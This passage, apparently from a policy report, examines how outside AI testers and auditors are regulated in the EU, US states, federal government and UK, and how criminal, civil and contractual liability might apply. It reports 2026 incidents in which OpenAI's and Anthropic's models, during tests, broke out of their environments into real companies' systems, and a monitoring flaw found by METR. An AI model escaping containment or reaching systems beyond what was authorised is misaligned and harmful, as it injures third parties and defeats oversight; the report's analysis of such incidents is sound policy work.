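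When the European Commission tests a model itself, it can demand much deeper access than the code provides for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for everything the developer's employees can use, including the weights, and to make the developer switch off logging. The Commission must check the security protocols of any outside expert it appoints, and consider whether the expert has had contracts with that developer, or any other, in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, which is sensible, because many of the most experienced testers have had them and few other people have tested frontier models.

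The incidents of summer 2026 gave the AI Office its first case. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on subjects including "external evaluation", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

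Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion fits Anthropic's unreleased research model better than a model already on sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exclusion covers everything before release, the AI Office will have little authority over the stage at which outside testers handle the least restricted models.

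### American and British rules

| Place | Rule on outside testers or auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Independent tests of the most advanced models | Voluntary code; the AI Act behind it is binding |
| Illinois | Yearly independent audit of large developers | Compulsory from 2028 |
| California | Large developers describe their use of third parties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers describe their use of third parties | In force from January 2027 |
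| US federal government | Early government access to leading models | Voluntary |
| UK | Support for a market in AI assurance | No duty to test or audit |

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, in 2026. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have any other financial interest in the other, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, published before the governor signed the bill. The auditor can read unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the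 audit report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The developer still picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has the same reason as a tester to please the developer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Large developers must describe how they use third parties, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A developer could apparently comply while using very few third parties, as long as it described this accurately.

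In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is hard to tell what the administration expects of private testers.

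The British government is trying to build up the AI assurance profession before regulating it. Its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (September 2025) proposes a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems, along with a fund for new methods. It doesn't require developers to give anyone access to their systems.

### How an audit differs from an adversarial test

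Illinois will require audits, which differ from adversarial tests. An adversarial tester tries to make something fail and reports what broke, while an auditor gathers evidence on whether a company meets a particular rule or lives up to a claim such as "we monitor every AI agent that works inside the company". Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

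An attack can supply evidence for an audit. The flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring would have been strong evidence against the claim in that example. But either exercise can miss what the other finds. A model may withstand every attack even though staff ignore the company's safety rules. A company may also follow weak rules perfectly, which matters in Illinois because the developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks.

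Brundage and colleagues also recommend which of their four assurance levels different developers should meet. They regard level 1 as the best of current practice and the right starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2, which covers the whole organisation, is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 4, which isn't feasible yet, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

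An Illinois audit won't automatically match any of these levels. The auditor's right to unredacted documents would fit level 2, but an auditor who only compared one company document with another would provide much less assurance than level 2.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, for example when the company releases a new model or alters a filter. They warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit is too infrequent for those conclusions, but it suits matters that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

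### Were the break-ins crimes?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) analyse how it might apply to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in *AI Gone Rogue*. All three are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, which sells advice on such cases. Most offences under the Act require intent, but they think one provision could apply to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless.

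The weakness of this theory is that the access itself must be intentional, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. There is no sign that Irregular or its clients meant a model to enter a real company's systems.

Cohen and colleagues cite two precedents. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program had spread across a network and damaged computers without further direction from him. In 2021, a court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had harmed a customer's car. The weakness of both precedents is that Morris and Porsche meant their software to reach other people's machines, even if they didn't mean it to do damage.

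The theory fits OpenAI's internal accident better, because OpenAI knowingly left one link between its test environment and the outside world. It fits Irregular's tests worst, because nobody involved seems to have known about the open connection. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), similarly argues that a person who knowingly did what these agents did would be committing a crime, but an agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorised.

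The June executive order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues think companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier. The order may make prosecution more likely, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

On 5 August, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose AI agents had entered private customer accounts. The ruling gives little guidance on models that act on their own because, as the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes, Perplexity's agents were acting for human users. That month, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether the police had contacted them or any victims were considering legal action, but none of them answered.

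### Developer, vendor or both?

A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. According to the Independent Tribune, the victim would have to show that a company failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen.

On the published facts, a victim of Irregular's tests could plausibly make that case against both companies. The vendor wrongly believed that the environment it built was sealed. The developer supplied a model that could hack and agreed to run it without the usual filters. Neither company checked the network, and courts tend to have less sympathy for a company that skipped a two-minute check than for one that missed something obscure.

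A victim could sue both, and each could then claim against the other. One expert compared this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer. If the parties to the test can't agree on who was supposed to block the connection, a court would have to decide from their contract and emails.

During 2026 it became easier to prove that harm from a test was foreseeable. In January, when an early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems, a developer could have argued that nobody expected a test to end this way, although Irregular's own research on misbehaving agents would have weakened that argument. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, a company that ran a hacking test without checking its connections would have found the argument much harder to make.

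Defendants could also argue that they took reasonable measures or that the victim's own security was poor. Weak passwords did help the models in several cases. A California law, AB 316, stops a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. The company can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility, so a developer and its vendor could still blame each other.

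Victims may not think a lawsuit is worth the cost. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue OpenAI, although he worried about agents whose creators aren't accountable for the agents' actions. The new Illinois and New York laws won't help victims much because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, private parties can't sue under them.

Regulators may therefore matter more than courts for now. Besides the EU's requests, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things. It isn't publicly clear whether those incidents include the break-ins at Irregular. Even if they do, a consumer protection case would depend on how Anthropic and OpenAI treated or misled their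 customers, and the companies that the models attacked might not be customers.

### Contracts, insurance and the duty to warn

A contract between a developer and a vendor can include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. Irregular and its clients haven't published their contracts. An indemnity settles which side pays in the end, but it doesn't bind the victim, and it protects the other side only as far as the company that made the promise can pay.

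A developer that hires a small firm for dangerous tests should expect to bear most of a large loss, even if the firm has promised to cover all of it. Suppose a court holds the two jointly liable for $10 million. If the firm has $2 million of insurance and few other assets, the developer pays the remaining $8 million. Developers also gain little by demanding an unlimited indemnity from a university laboratory, which would probably have to turn down the work.

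Insurance could fill the gap if insurers agree to cover it. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of the people who approved it. They present this as a defence against a charge of recklessness. The same record could help someone harmed by the test if it showed that nobody had tested the containment measures.

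Reporting rules are mostly meant to inform the authorities. Under the EU's code, a developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so if they counted as serious breaches, its first report was due by 29 July. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it sent one. New York will require a report within 72 hours, and California requires one within 15 days. Both states' rules cover only "critical safety incidents", and a break-in that exposed a few hundred rows of data may not qualify.

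The victim needs the warning sooner than a regulator does, because it can't change its passwords or tell its customers until it knows about the break-in. The victims in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's spokesperson declined to name them (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so their customers can learn what happened only from the victims. A testing contract could require whichever side discovers a break-in to warn the victim within 24 hours, without waiting for the other side's approval.

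### Three ways to approve testers

Developers mostly choose their own testers today. This is the fastest method, and it leaves the decision with the company that would lose the most if a tester leaked its secrets. A developer can also accept an unknown researcher with a good idea without waiting for a committee. But a small or academic tester without contacts may never get a reply, and has nobody to appeal to. The EU code's published selection criteria should help a little, since a rejected applicant could cite them.

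With private accreditation, an independent body checks testers once and every developer can rely on the result. The body can withdraw approval from a tester that proves careless or too friendly to its clients. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certificate, with endorsements for particular specialities. They would put an "auditor of auditors" above the testing firms, modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors, and the government would approve its standards.

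The fixed costs of accreditation would burden small testers most. If fees, security reviews and insurance came to an illustrative $100,000 a year, they would take 2% of a vendor's $5 million income but 25% of a university group's $400,000 grant. Cheaper accreditation tiers for people who never handle model weights or models with reduced safeguards would reduce that burden.

A government licence would have the most force. A state can check police and intelligence records that a private body can't see, punish a tester who breaks the rules, and compel developers to admit the testers it has approved. No government yet licenses AI testers in this way. The Commission's new regulation allows for a standing list of experts, but only for the Commission's own tests. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office to go further and run a clear accreditation scheme for outside evaluators, partly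 so that developers feel safe sharing information with them.

Licensing would also be the slowest method, and security clearance could shut out foreign researchers, who make up much of the field. A government could refuse a licence to a tester whose findings embarrassed it or a company it favoured. If the licence covered every kind of test, an unlicensed student who probed a public chatbot for flaws would be breaking the law. The state could avoid most of this harm by licensing only work with model weights, helpful-only models or weapons material, and leaving the testing of public models to anyone who follows safe-harbor rules.
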